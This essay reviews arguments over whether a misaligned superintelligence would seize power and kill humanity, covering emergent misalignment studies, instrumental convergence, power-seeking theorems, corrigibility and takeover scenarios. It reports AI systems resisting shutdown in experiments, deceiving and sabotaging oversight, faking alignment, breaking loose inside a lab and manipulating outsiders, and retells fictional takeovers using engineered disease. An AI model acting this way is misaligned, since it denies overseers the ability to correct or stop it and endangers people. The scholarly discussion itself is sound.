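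Pope thinks the problem is far easier than the school does. "I honestly think alignment has been basically solved," he said in an October 2023 debate with Liron Shapira, who shares most of Yudkowsky's views and later published the transcript as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope credited imitating human demonstrations and rewarding answers that human raters prefer. He compared alignment to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would fail in a modern sports car, he argued, but engineers have improved suspensions along with engines, and nobody doubts that they can keep doing so. Pope allowed that he could be wrong. He expected current methods to work imperfectly on superintelligence but well enough to avoid human extinction.

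Shapira objected that raters will one day be unable to judge an AI's answers. They can easily mark down an answer that praises Hitler, but they can't tell whether a long DNA sequence is a medicine or a plague. Pope replied that a system's abilities stay close to its data, so an AI that could design such sequences must have learned from evidence about which designs work. He thought people would be able to understand at least some of that evidence and use it to give feedback.

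This reply works poorly in fields where a computer can check the results. AI had far surpassed people at Go years before the debate, and it has since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. No comparable program can check whether an AI's goals are good. This is an example of Yudkowsky's asymmetry, but it shows only that abilities can get ahead of human feedback, not that an AI's values will turn bad when they do.

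### Could slightly wrong values be good enough?

Grace doubts that an AI's values have to be exactly right. People's values differ, and they would probably still differ if everyone had unlimited time to think. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. "Human values" therefore cover a region rather than a point, and an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other human deciding the future. Whether an AI's values are acceptable depends on how far they are from that region and how much distance people can tolerate. Grace thinks nobody knows how close is close enough.

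She compares values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, which ruins the drawing, but a network trained on photographs almost never does. Someone listing human values from memory might likewise leave out boredom, and writing such a list was closer to the plan for giving AI its values when Yudkowsky made the argument in 2009. Networks that learn from examples tend to make many small errors instead.

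The ten-part example supports her. If the AI knows about all ten things but gives one of them half its proper weight, it assigns that one about 5.3 units and each of the others about 10.5. The worth of the future then falls from 10 to about 9.8, a loss of about 2 per cent, whereas it falls to zero if the AI leaves one value out entirely.

Yudkowsky's later comment partly answers Grace. He worries less about the weights than about what each term means at its extreme. A program that generates faces only has to produce an ordinary one, whereas the image that scores highest on a network's idea of a face might not look like a face to a person. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes recognising cats in new photographs from creating the most cat-like image possible, which he expects to require a much more accurate concept. Grace's comparison therefore works well for an AI that acts in fairly ordinary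 ways, but less well for one that remakes the world to maximise something.

If that answer is right, though, it applies to people too. Carlsmith notes that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility also imply that one human's values, pursued to the extreme, would be disastrous by another's standards. Anyone who would trust a decent stranger with the future has to explain why an AI is different. Carlsmith suggests that AIs are much less like humans than humans are like one another. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how far AIs are from humans, which Grace wanted someone to measure.

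Grace makes an important exception for an AI that understands its situation, which might pretend to have the values its trainers want until they release it. Its real values could then be anything, and no one could infer them from the small errors in its imitation.

### Understanding and caring

Language models already seem to know what people value. They can explain why a lie would hurt someone and notice when an instruction has an obvious unstated limit. Critics often conclude from this that the problem of specifying human values has gone away.

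The school replies, as it does about moral truths, that a system can know what is good without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a network can predict what kind people say without becoming kind, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of the book's supplement, describes a language model as something that moves easily between characters. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but it has also encouraged them. Yudkowsky and Soares want to know what drives the machinery that selects the character, and they don't think the character's opinions about ethics answer this.

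Knowing and caring are distinct, but they may not be independent. A model must have a concept before that concept can become a motive, so Carlsmith thinks that learning human concepts early makes human-like motives more likely. He also finds it significant that simple methods have produced assistants that behave reasonably well outside the situations they were trained on. When current models misbehave, they are usually trying to finish a task, playing a recognisable character or acting on a recognisable value such as helpfulness. He had not seen a clear case of one going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal.

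Carlsmith accuses some pessimists of treating the evidence inconsistently. They counted it as a bad sign when Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, behaved in disturbing ways, but not as a good sign that so few later chatbots have done the same. One reader answered that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic before Sydney, and that Sydney did not make them much more so. An AI that wanted only reward would also behave well as long as people could control it, so good behaviour is weak evidence against their view. This clears them of bias, but if weak AIs would behave well whether or not the school is right, their behaviour can't support the school either.

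### Safe machines with alien motives

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the most detailed reply to this part of the book. Carlsmith published it in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. He thinks AIs built with current methods may well have strange motives. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would create a world that people would find worthless. But he denies that developers need to build an AI like that. He thinks they need one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, and that an AI can do this even if its motives are odd.

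Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that cares about "schmonesty", an invented concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would have stopped the AI from deceiving people to gain power, schmonesty may stop it too, since the two concepts need to agree only in the dangerous situations that the AI meets. Where they disagree, the AI might do something merely odd. He thinks the book shows that an AI's motives will generalise imperfectly, but that it concludes too readily from this that they will fail catastrophically.

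He also thinks that rules about actions are less fragile than goals about outcomes. Honesty, for example, removes some options and leaves a person to choose among the rest for other reasons. An AI would put less pressure on the exact boundaries of such a concept than on those of a quantity it was trying to maximise.

Carlsmith describes four things that affect whether an AI would try to take power. Ambition is how much it wants the power, and satisfaction is how content it is with the best permitted option. Inhibition is its aversion to the methods it would have to use, and failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. If p is the chance of success, a simple way to combine them is that the AI makes the attempt when

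p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction

Let ambition be 100, failure aversion 50, inhibition 20 and satisfaction 30. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of success, the left side is −25 and it does nothing. At 99 per cent, the left side is 78.5 and it makes the attempt. Raising inhibition to 80 lowers the left side to 18.5, and the AI again does nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange drives will almost certainly have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy. Carlsmith replies that such a drive gives the AI some ambition, but not necessarily enough to make the attempt. The school's argument is much stronger if success is nearly certain and the AI has so many routes to power that some break none of its rules.

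Carlsmith takes that last possibility seriously. An AI that will not lie may find a way to take over without lying, and one that is only slightly averse to lying may lie if it would gain enough. A reader of the essay was even more doubtful, expecting companies to train AIs mainly to achieve results. On this view, the most capable part of the AI will aim at results, and its rules will be a thin outer layer that it learns to work around. Premise 4 covers whether developers could build an AI that accepts correction without such a conflict, and premise 6 covers whether they could find out in time.

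The essay therefore weakens premise 3 without refuting it. It shows that a machine could have the wrong goals, in the school's sense, and still be safe, and that the book has not established how wrong the goals must be before people die. Carlsmith's case is strongest for AIs of moderate ability, which he hopes will help align their successors. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to keep a superintelligence obedient.

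### Emergent misalignment

Both sides have claimed the results of a February 2025 experiment as support. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

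Betley's team found this almost by accident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the team had trained the models to see whether the models would admit to writing unsafe code. The models also gave themselves low marks for alignment with human values, so the team checked whether those marks were accurate. Researchers who rated a list of possible results before learning which were real found the actual results very surprising.

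The effect was far from constant. The model gave a bad answer about half the time when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and less often elsewhere. Several comparisons helped to isolate the cause:

- Training on secure code did not produce it.
- Training on the same insecure code did not produce it if the user had asked for flawed examples for a computer security class.
- Training the model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger made it misbehave in other ways only after that trigger.
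- Training on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, produced some of it.

The security-class result suggests that the flawed code mattered because of what it implied about its author. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and the model seems to have taken on that person's whole character.

Later experiments support this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice. They also produced the effect by rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this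 pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar test on a smaller open model. Blocking a few directions of activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

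Yudkowsky had not predicted the result, and he called it "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". He had thought a model might learn to write secure code and to please its users as separate behaviours. The experiment suggested that training had linked many kinds of good behaviour, so that changing one changes the others. If so, training an AI to behave well in the cases developers can check may make it behave well in other cases too. Wang and colleagues found something close to this when they restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with only 200 harmless examples.

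He did not conclude that superintelligence would be safe. He thought the tangle was a sign of immaturity, as if the model had memorised a million routes through a town instead of drawing a map, and that a more capable AI would remove the link by separating its knowledge from its preferences. The good news, in his view, was that people might be able to use more powerful AIs than he had expected before one turned on them. Yudkowsky and Soares later called the result a minor positive. They doubted that the model's general direction of "goodness" matches real goodness closely enough to serve as a superintelligence's goal, or that anyone could make an AI pursue that and nothing else.

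Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the finding bad news. He already believed that good training carries over widely, since it had been fairly easy to make models both helpful and harmless. He was surprised only that harm carries over just as widely, and from seemingly unrelated training. He also thought the finding implied that a model's values come largely from its original training on text, which is expensive to repeat. Pope drew the practical lesson that developers struggle to notice side effects they don't know to look for. Turner and Yudkowsky largely agree about what happened, but they disagree about whether it was good news because they started with different expectations.

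The evidence since then gives some support to both. Wang and colleagues found that when they trained models on ordinary human-written data containing errors, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to start with. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly malicious either, though they did deceive people and sabotage oversight more often. Developers may therefore be unlikely to create a broadly malicious model by accident. But misalignment can be hard to detect. Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with Evans describes a model that learned 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person, such as a favourite composer, worked out that they fitted Hitler and began to identify as him. A careful check of the training data would have found nothing wrong. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a common remedy,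 mixing insecure code with examples of good behaviour, on several models. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, looked aligned on the standard tests whatever the mixture, but when its instructions mentioned coding, it misbehaved more often the more insecure code it had seen.

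## Premise 4: almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

An AI with strange goals is dangerous only if pursuing them brings it into conflict with people. The school thinks pursuing them usually would, because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to want the same things as means to those goals. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it will normally do better if it keeps running, has more money and computers, and nobody can stop it.

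The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. Four years later, Bostrom gave the standard definition of a convergent instrumental value as something that would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things.

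Yudkowsky (2025), in *Instrumental Convergence*, imagines landing on a distant planet and finding giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. A visitor could tell that somebody had built this machine for a purpose without knowing which one, because it would be useful for a great many purposes.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the usual candidates for convergent goals: survival, resources, information, greater intelligence, open options and unchanged final goals. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, says of survival that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The reason to keep one's goals unchanged is less obvious. If someone rewired a paperclip maximiser to want as few paperclips as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so the maximiser has a reason to prevent the change. Tarsney treats most of these goals as kinds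 of power, since each makes an agent better able to get what it wants.

The claim about unchanged goals has its own critics. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss 2025) introduces a paper by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it isn't a failure to pursue a goal the agent has. That may be right about rationality, but it offers little reassurance about a machine that plans ahead, because before the rewiring the maximiser still wants paperclips and can foresee that there will be fewer of them.

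### How strong does the claim need to be?

Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this step and adds that neither claim tells us how far the agent will go. That makes three claims of increasing strength:

- Power is useful for achieving most final goals.
- Most intelligent agents would seek some power.
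- Most intelligent agents would seek so much power that, if they got it, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money is useful to nearly everyone, and most people work for it. But few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law, and fewer still want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, since it may care at least a little about their people.

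The argument that AI will cause extinction needs something close to the claim about total power, because an AI can seek power without harming anyone, for example by asking for a bigger budget. But the claim only has to hold for the agents that companies will build, not for most possible agents. Soares's estimate of 95 per cent requires it to hold for nearly all of the agents that companies will build. Someone who finds a 10 per cent risk of extinction intolerable can rely on a much weaker claim.

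How much power an AI has reason to seek depends on what it wants. Suppose a robot values a finished cup of coffee at 10 and everything else at 0. It has a 99 per cent chance of finishing the coffee, so making it has an expected value of 9.9. If the robot tried to seize the building first, there would be a 5 per cent risk that someone would catch it and stop it for good. If it wasn't caught, its chance of finishing the coffee would rise to 99.9 per cent. Seizing the building first therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 9.99, or about 9.5, so the robot makes the coffee without doing so.

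A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible is in a very different position. If its factory can make a million paperclips and the planet's resources would make a trillion, a 1 per cent chance of taking the planet is worth as much to it as 10,000 such factories. A commenter on *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* made the general claim that subgoals converge as a goal's time horizon goes to infinity. So the dispute under premise 2 about whether AIs will have lasting goals matters here too.

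Small goals give only weak protection. The robot leaves the building alone only because seizing it is risky. If it could not fail, seizing the building would be worth 9.99 and leaving it alone 9.9, so a robot that valued only coffee would have no reason to hold back. But a mild dislike of frightening the staff, worth just 0.1, would be enough to stop it. The premise is therefore most secure for an AI that is almost sure to succeed and almost wholly indifferent to people.

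Thorstad argues that the usual informal argument, that AIs will be misaligned and that misaligned AIs will try to disempower humanity, leaves out this indifference. An AI that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be technically misaligned but harmless. The argument requires an AI that hardly minds if people lose control, or that wants something else enough to outweigh that concern. Thorstad grants that systems learn wrong goals. One system, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. But these were simple systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The school distinguishes knowing what people value from caring about it, and this refusal may show only that GPT-4o knows.

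### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to formalize the claim mathematically. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and four co-authors. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. At every step the agent moves to a state and collects its reward, and rewards count for less the later they come.

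A hypothetical robot can either shut itself down, which leaves it in a single state forever, or enter a room with three places that it can move between freely. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A patient robot goes to the state worth 4 and stays there. Of the 24 possible orders, six assign the 4 to shutdown and 18 to a place in the room, so the robot avoids shutdown under three-quarters of them. If the room had 99 places and every state had a different reward, the robot would avoid shutdown under 99 per cent of the possible orders.

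Turner's team measured the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Apart from some adjustments for timing, this is

power of a state = average, over possible rewards, of the best long-run reward available from it

If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5. For a very patient robot, the room has a power of 0.75, because the highest of three such numbers is 0.75 on average. More generally, the theorem shows that when the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make the first state more powerful as make the second more powerful. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options tends to be the best policy.

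Power in this sense is only the ability to get whatever one wants. As Thorstad notes, an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to seek it too. The paper also conjectures that patient agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but the theorems do not establish this.

Thorstad raises another objection to the counting. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states and the room still has three, the robot enters Dreamland under about 97 per cent of the possible preference orders. If that figure is reliable, developers could make most AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland. If it is unreliable because a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is little evidence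 about shutdown either. A defender could reply that controlling a planet opens up futures that differ in ways that matter for many goals. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what AIs will care about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to require few such assumptions.

The shuffling is doubtful too. Upbringing shapes a person's preferences, as training shapes an AI's. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck, and adding blackmail and murder to their options doesn't make them much more likely to commit a crime. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to allow for training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best performance on the training cases. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, on this assumption,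 an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have at best an even chance of leaving an albino snake alone.

Turner has also become a critic of the approach. In a note to *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an AI's goals. The idea of inner misalignment also relies on this distinction between an AI's reward function and its goals.

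The argument from the theorems therefore depends mostly on premise 3. Counting the possible goals is a reasonable guide to what an AI will do if training leaves its goals almost unconstrained in new situations, but the count is irrelevant if good behaviour carries over as well as the recognition of cats does.

### How much can anyone predict without knowing the goal?

By Thorstad's account, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown may tend to favour choices that keep its options open. But such an agent would not necessarily make its options as secure as possible, and disempowering humanity might even close some off by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AIs will seek power in a worrying sense without assuming more about what they want.

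Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about agents and their surroundings, but thinks the idea is partly right. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney supposes that its utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance and none ruled out. A goal is convergent if such an agent would be more likely than not to pursue it, and power meets this condition. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power. For example, a laboratory and a shipping line make different outcomes possible, so an agent with unknown goals can't be expected to prefer either.

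Near-absolute power is a special case, because an agent that controlled everything could do whatever the laboratory or the shipping line allowed and much else. It would lose nothing by taking control, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This supports the school's argument, since the school expects a superintelligence to have such a chance. It also makes premise 4 depend on premise 5, because the less likely a takeover is to succeed, the less convergence helps predict whether an AI would attempt one.

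Even then, Tarsney's conclusion is far milder than Soares's. Tarsney concludes that if agents tend to seek power by default, developers about to release an AI should not be extremely confident that they have trained the tendency out of it. Tarsney is unsure whether removing it will be hard.

Others would drop the idea altogether. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept has always been so murky that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction about the real world, and suspects that no definition could fix it. Arepo, who claims no expertise, groups it with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, which have seldom come true. Arepo also warns that takeover scenarios based on the concept may justify warlike and nationalistic sentiment.

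Tarsney's paper answers the charge of incoherence well, because its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about. But it also supports part of the complaint. Even this definition leaves many of an agent's choices unpredictable, and most people who use the phrase "instrumental convergence" have no such definition in mind.

### The shutdown problem

Developers could avoid much of the danger by building an AI that lets people correct it, whatever its other goals are. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others, lists four conditions for an AI to be corrigible. The AI must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive them, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve their ability to correct it as it develops.

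The coffee robot shows why this is difficult. Suppose again that finished coffee is worth 10 to it, and that it gets 0 if someone shuts it down first. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and otherwise the robot is sure to finish:

leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

disable the button: 10

So the robot disables the button, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't finish the coffee once it is switched off.

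Soares and his colleagues examined a fix that compensates the robot for the value it would lose when the button is pressed. If the robot gets 10 whenever someone presses the button, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, the same as disabling it, so the robot has no motive to interfere. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and mending it would take time worth 0.1 to the robot, mending is worth 9.9 and ignoring the fault is worth 10. For the same reason, the robot would not put a button in a second robot that it built to help.

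The reward for a button press must also be exact. If it is 8, leaving the button alone is worth 9.4, so the robot still prefers to disable it. If it is 12, the robot does best by pressing the button itself or provoking someone else to press it.

In a different approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot serves people's preferences without being certain what they are, so it can learn from a request to stop. Suppose the robot thinks carrying on has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of doing harm worth −100. The expected value of carrying on is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If a request to stop raises the chance of harm to 20 per cent, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the robot is better off shutting down. This works only if the robot cares about the harm and thinks people may know something it doesn't. A superintelligence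 might conclude that it has nothing more to learn from people.

Thorstad uses a similar idea against a theorem by Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who looked for ways round the coherence theorems. In 2024 Thornley proved from six assumptions that an agent will try to stop people pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to get when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad compares asking an AI to shut down with telling a dog to drop something disgusting it has picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but obeys. Likewise, an AI that is asked to shut down has reason to think that carrying on may be disastrous, and would be disobeying if it tampered with the button. An AI that gave real weight to people's wishes would often comply.

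Thornley's theorem therefore implies catastrophe only if an AI cares so little about what people want that it carries on after an emphatic warning. Thorstad thinks this assumption needs a separate argument. The school would say that premise 3 is that argument, so the objection will persuade mainly those who already doubt premise 3.

Experiments have not settled the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Thorstad infers that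 most of the problem lay in unclear instructions and in one unusual model. That is a fair reading of the test, but little was at stake beyond finishing the maths problems, so it can't show how an AI with more ambitious goals would respond.

Thorstad also objects that the remedies make agents perform worse. Cullen and colleagues (2026) built on Thornley's work by training simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that lengthens the game. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game two. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. Thorstad calls such a loss a "safety tax" and thinks developers should establish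 how real the danger is before accepting the loss.

The school could use this against him, since Yudkowsky already expects the first AGI to lack restrictions that would make it less useful.

### Is ambition a human inheritance?

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that a machine would seek power. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people have both intelligence and a drive to dominate because both came from natural selection, which is a competition, and that an engineered system need not have that drive. According to a comment on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker accused people worried about AI of needlessly projecting a "will to power" onto software in an earlier debate.

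In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such contests reward clever put-downs more than truth. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that makes paperclips out of human bodies.

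Alexander (2026) replied in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker had argued that his opponents treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated to omniscience, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others and has to learn about the world by observing it. Alexander answered that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He also reminded Pinker of a 2022 debate about whether larger models would learn to add one trophy to two. Pinker had guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did.

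This is a good defence of premise 1, but it doesn't address motive, since a machine could be brilliant and have no goals. In the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) identifies Alexander's relevant belief, that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it. Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, well below the school's figures.

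Pinker's longer reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the ending of *AI 2027*. An AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker presents this as a doomsday forecast that deserves scepticism. But the scenario does not depend on a will to power, because Consensus-1 kills people to clear land it wants to use.

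The school argues that an AI has reason to seek power as a means to almost any goal, so its argument doesn't depend on machines loving power. The coffee robot disables its off switch without any taste for dominance or survival. Pinker is probably right that evolution gave humans a taste for dominance that machines need not share, and the essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* makes a related case that the abilities of current AI come from optimisation for doing tasks and not from selection for survival, but neither point refutes the school's argument.

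Pinker's point is stronger against the claim about total power. Power sought as a means is worth only what it adds to the goal, while someone who loves power for its own sake may never have enough. Anyone who stops assuming that the machine wants power for its own sake therefore has to explain why its goal would lead it to take over the world. The goal of making "as many paperclips as possible" would explain this, but only if training produces goals like that.

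Machines might also inherit human ambition, because they learn from human writing. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that training can give a model a tendency to seek power for its own sake, for instance through the character it learns to play. If such a model were very good at hacking but bad at judging whether a larger plan could work, it might carry out dangerous attacks as part of a hopeless bid for power. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from an AI that seeks power only when it has worked out that it can win.

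## Premise 5: a misaligned superintelligence would win, and humans would die

The case for expecting an AI to seek power is strongest when the AI is almost sure to succeed, so the school also has to show that a superintelligence would be. This premise claims that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could overpower humanity and that it would leave nobody alive. Many people, including some of the school's best-informed critics, accept the first claim but doubt the second.

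### Losing to a better player

Someone playing Stockfish, the leading chess program, can be sure of losing without knowing how. They only need to know that Stockfish is much better than they are, whereas predicting its moves would take a player as good as Stockfish. The school argues that people can likewise expect to lose to a misaligned superintelligence without knowing how it would win. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who describes the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

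MIRI's researchers think the real world is even worse for the weaker side, because it allows far more kinds of move. They picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people. Each scientist would do nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects such a nation to win for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

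The reviewer in The Argument, a parent, finds an example from family life more convincing. A five-year-old with superglue all over her hands is astounded that her parents know who took it, because she can't tell which clues give her away. The reviewer thinks a superintelligence would see through most human plans to trap or trick it just as easily. The reviewer also doubts that people would carry out even a perfect plan, since many already run AI-written code without checking it.

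In both comparisons, though, the winner has more than intelligence. The parents also have the money and the keys. Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent, and with only a king against a full set it would lose to any competent player. At noughts and crosses, no machine can beat a careful child, since the game leaves too little room for skill. The school's argument therefore assumes that a superintelligence would start with enough resources and that the physical world rewards skill as chess does. MIRI argues that people will supply the resources, because companies build AI to have large effects on the world, and an AI buried underground with no connections would be harmless but useless.

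### Two stories of defeat

If nobody can predict a better player's moves, any specific takeover story can only be an illustration. The middle part of the 2025 book follows a fictional AI called Sable, which explores many ways to gain power. It eventually releases an engineered disease that seems mild but later causes cancers, and people turn to the AI for cures, which makes them more dependent on it. As The Argument's reviewer notes, Yudkowsky and Soares are careful to say that they are not predicting these events.

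Yudkowsky gives an older example in the edited version of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI hosts. An AI with internet access gets a person who doesn't know they are helping an AI to carry out the first step towards building a microscopic factory. The factory's products spread around the world unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as effective.

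He recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes proteins fold into. That objection became less common after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict them. The episode is a reason to be careful about calling a problem unsolvable, but predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working machine from proteins. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Soares, doubts that efficient machines of this kind are possible at all. If they are impossible, the example can't serve as a lower bound, and the school has to rely on the general argument that something else would work.

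MIRI's researchers add that an AI could try many approaches at once and would need only one to succeed. Trying many helps the AI if the approaches fail for different reasons. But if they all require moving a great deal of matter without anyone noticing, one obstacle could stop them all.

### Materials, logistics and detection

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that such an obstacle exists. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could outdo the best humans, but doubts that they could kill nearly everyone. Extinction scenarios tend to contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh thinks they treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked. Hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever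 the planner is, and somebody would notice the preparations for a coordinated worldwide attack.

MIRI's researchers concede that physical work limits how much an AI gains by thinking faster, just as waiting for experiments limits research. But they think a superintelligence would plan like the designers of space probes, relying on simulations and running few physical tests. They also expect it to favour tiny machines or engineered organisms, which work much faster than large ones.

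Much of this dispute depends on how quickly the AI's equipment could multiply. A one-kilogram machine that copies itself needs 50 doublings to reach a trillion tonnes, roughly the mass of everything humans have built. That would take about seven weeks if each doubling took a day, or fifty years if each took a year, as it might for mines and ordinary factories. Kaveh's objection is therefore powerful against an AI that depends on heavy industry, but much weaker against one that can make something that grows like bacteria.

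An AI might also get people to do the hauling. MIRI expects the AI to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. In *AI 2027*, the scenario Kaveh criticises, the AI kills people only after its factories have spread so far that humans are in the way. Governments and companies that wanted the products would have good reason to help build the factories. The logistics would then be those of an ordinary industrial boom, but the boom would take years and be visible to everyone.

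Recent experience with detection is mixed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company did not give even a partial account until the end of July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an AI manipulated people outside the company. So agents can act in the world for weeks before the public finds out, and they can exploit human trust. But none of OpenAI's groups of agents lasted, and keeping a worldwide attack secret from every government would be far harder.

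People may also have better defences by then. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky, expects advanced nanotechnology to develop gradually and in many hands, with defences developing alongside it. Another commenter replied that nobody has a theory of how much ability each extra investment in AI will add, so a sudden jump is possible. They are continuing an old disagreement about takeoff speed. If takeoff is slow, the superintelligence faces a world full of other powerful AIs, and the chess comparison no longer fits because it has only one strong player and one weak one.

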